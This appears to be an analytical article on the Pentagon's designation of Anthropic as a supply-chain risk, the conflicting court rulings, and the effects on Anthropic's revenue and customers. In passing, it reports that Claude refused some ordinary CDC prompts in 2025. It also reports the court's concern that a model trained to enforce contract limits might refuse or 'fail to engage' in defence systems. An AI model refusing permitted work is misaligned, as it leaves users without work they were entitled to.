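Lin doubted that officials had feared sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of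 free speech. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The appeals court ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating its design, and held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

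The two limits were contract terms, so the majority also had to explain how they could affect the software. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Although Anthropic can't change a model already in use, it trains the model that replaces it.

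The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. The government's main example in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before approving it, so it could reject one that refused orders. But a short test can miss a rare refusal, just as it can miss a rare error. A bank might trust a careful developer despite that risk. Anthropic is the developer best known for safety, but its reputation made the Pentagon more suspicious, because the company had shown that it would put its principles ahead of a customer's wishes.

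Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because the surrounding words describe sabotage and malice. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor could "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review says the ruling could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the government could apply the same reasoning to any frontier developer.

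| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the judges thought the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, permanent injunction | Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work for it |

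The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons, which affects what we can infer about customers from the case. If the D.C. Circuit is right, a large buyer rejected a usage restriction, but if Lin is right, officials punished a supplier for criticising them in public. Neither court found that the Pentagon had objected to alignment research or published safety policies, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's advocacy for AI safety.

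Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI against the company when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to reopen the case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests rarely succeed, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the designation remains in force.

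On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the California record, so a customer who heard only Michael would have thought Anthropic far more restrictive than the court found.

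### What Anthropic told the courts it would lose

Anthropic sued on 9 March and supported its case with sworn statements from its executives. According to Business Standard, the executives said more than 100 business customers had contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. They said a financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, and a $15 million contract was on hold. The dispute had also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions, they said. They added that a partner had replaced Claude with a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future business.

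At a hearing the next day, Anthropic's lawyer added that a drug company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months, according to Business Standard. He also said a financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, which may be part of the $180 million.

The executives forecast much larger losses. They expected Anthropic to lose more than $150 million a year in current and future Pentagon contracts almost immediately. They also expected it to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. They thought the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

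Anthropic had a strong reason to make the damage look serious, because a court normally grants an emergency injunction only if the company would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair later. The executives were under oath, so they took a legal risk if they misreported a contract that a customer had already cut. Judges could also check such a claim against emails and contracts. The executives' forecasts were harder to prove false because they depended on guesses about how customers would behave.

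The business that Anthropic said customers had cut, paused or disrupted comes to about $300 million if the four largest claims don't overlap. That total includes talks that may have resumed and contracts that may have run for several years. Many more customers would have had to leave for the losses to reach billions. The executives arrived at their figure by "adjusting for how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading" of the government's actions. The maximal reading was the one in Hegseth's post, that even a contractor's work for private clients could not involve Claude.

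Lin suspended that ban less than three weeks after the executives made their forecasts. In April the National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that the administration was letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The forecast of billions depended on a ban that lasted only a month, so it was never properly tested. Its failure to come true doesn't show that the executives were wrong to worry.

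The D.C. Circuit found the figures less persuasive. When it refused to suspend the second designation on 8 April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also said the extent of the harm was "not fully clear", according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). The judges still accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

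### What happened to sales

The $300 million of business that Anthropic cited in March equals about 4% of the increase in its revenue between the first and second quarters of 2026, so Anthropic could have lost all of it without the loss being noticeable in its total revenue.

A much larger loss could have gone unnoticed too. If the dispute cost Anthropic $1 billion in the second quarter, its revenue without the dispute would have been $12.6 billion, and growth would have been 168% instead of 147%. No outsider could say which of those rates was normal for a company expanding so fast. Anthropic's shortage of computing power that spring could also have hidden the loss, just as it could have hidden a reaction to February's policy revision.

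The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation, partly because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because investors may have valued Anthropic's growth so highly that they paid more despite the dispute.

Government contracts themselves matter little to Anthropic's finances. The company's October prospectus puts them at less than 1% of revenue, which would be less than $163 million in the first half of 2026. The figure may be low partly because agencies stopped buying. But even the more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue that Anthropic had expected in March from the public sector is only about 1% of its annualized second-quarter revenue. The prospectus figure also leaves out contractors that use Claude in government work and private customers that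 worry about the government's opinion, so it is a poor measure of the losses Anthropic feared most.

Anthropic still said in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the events of February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). By then the company had seven months of sales records. A company risks lawsuits from investors if it calls a loss merely possible after it has happened, so this wording is weak evidence that Anthropic had not yet found a large loss.

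Agencies also kept using Claude when they needed it. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April. In October the General Services Administration signed its agreement for discounted Claude. This fits the view that customers buy performance, since the government went back to Anthropic for abilities it wanted even though its leaders had called the company a threat.

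### Whether the refusal won private customers

The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose by a record amount in March, about 1.3 percentage points more than it rose in February. Almost all of February's gain came before the exclusion. If the share would otherwise have kept growing at February's pace, the dispute added those 1.3 points. This estimate is fragile because the monthly gains were changing anyway and Claude Code was spreading among programmers at the same time.

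If firms moved to Anthropic because they admired its refusal, some should have left OpenAI, which signed with the Pentagon the same day. Ramp's figures imply that OpenAI's share fell by only about 0.7 points between January and March, then by 2.9 points in April. The April drop may include firms that cancelled in March but kept paying until their subscriptions ran out. But it came more than a month after the news, and product changes could also explain it.

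Ramp listed policy stances, product updates and billing changes among the reasons customers had turned against one developer or the other, but it did not estimate how many had moved for each reason. It also found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, though some of them could have switched long before the dispute.

Ramp's count shows gains better than it shows the losses Anthropic described. Because it counts firms and not dollars, it would not show that the financial technology company halved its contract. It also probably covers few of the big manufacturers that depend on defence contracts.

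The court records have the opposite bias. Anthropic was trying to prove harm, so it had reason to list customers who left but not those who joined because they approved of the refusal. Nearly all the individual cases on record are therefore losses. Without the same detail on new customers, nobody can tell whether the refusal won Anthropic more private business than it lost.

### Safety stance, political conflict and legal risk

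Customers who reacted to the dispute may have done so because they approved or disapproved of the two limits, worried about dealing with a company the president had attacked, or feared breaking the rules of their own government contracts.

The limits had little direct effect on private customers. A bank has no need for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It might still have concluded that Anthropic keeps its word under pressure, or that Anthropic might later refuse something the bank wanted. None of the customers' reported complaints was about either limit. Amodei had publicly discussed the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, and newspapers covered the disagreement for weeks before the exclusion. Anthropic gained customers quickly during that time, so the stance alone evidently didn't drive many away.

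Political conflict fits the complaints better. The financial technology company said it was unwilling to spend more because of the "situation" with the Pentagon, and the hundred or so worried customers asked about the repercussions of associating with Anthropic. A bank depends on federal regulators and a drug company depends on the Food and Drug Administration, so each has reason to avoid the president's enemies even when no rule requires it. Customers also worried that if the government could damage a supplier this badly, they might have to replace Claude at short notice. In June, export controls then made two of Anthropic's models unavailable to everyone. Anthropic lists both the Pentagon dispute and the export controls in its prospectus as examples of government action that could hurt its business.

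Legal risk affects a narrower group, but it can make a contractor drop Anthropic regardless of its opinion of the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that firms with the relevant clause in their contracts may have to find where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The ban applies to use "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the question.

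Anthropic could lose more users than the ban covers. For example, a manufacturer might have 10,000 employees who use Claude, 500 of whom work on defence contracts. If it can't easily separate their software from everyone else's, it may move all 10,000 to another model, and Anthropic would lose 20 times as many users as the ban covers.

Contractors had reacted before the first injunction. Trade associations told the California court that their members were facing terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. The partner that switched models for its work at the Food and Drug Administration was in a similar position. Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Claude, so the partner could not have kept selling it to the FDA even if it admired Anthropic's stance.

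The timing of the rulings could help separate these causes. Lin's injunction in March reduced the legal risk for many firms, while Anthropic's limits and its quarrel with the president did not change. If the paused negotiations resumed in April, customers had mainly been worried about the legal risk. If they did not, politics or the stance itself is the more likely cause. Anthropic knows what happened to those deals but has not said publicly. The September ruling made it more likely that defence contractors would have to stop using Claude in Pentagon work. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic still rose in October, but the ruling may have affected few of them.

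Ramp could also match its customers to public records of federal contractors. If contractors cut their spending on Claude in March while similar firms without contracts did not, legal risk would be the likely reason. If banks and drug companies without contracts also cut back, but software companies did not, fear of the government would be a better explanation. If spending rose fastest at firms with neither contracts nor a powerful regulator, that would be the first good evidence that the refusal itself had won Anthropic customers.
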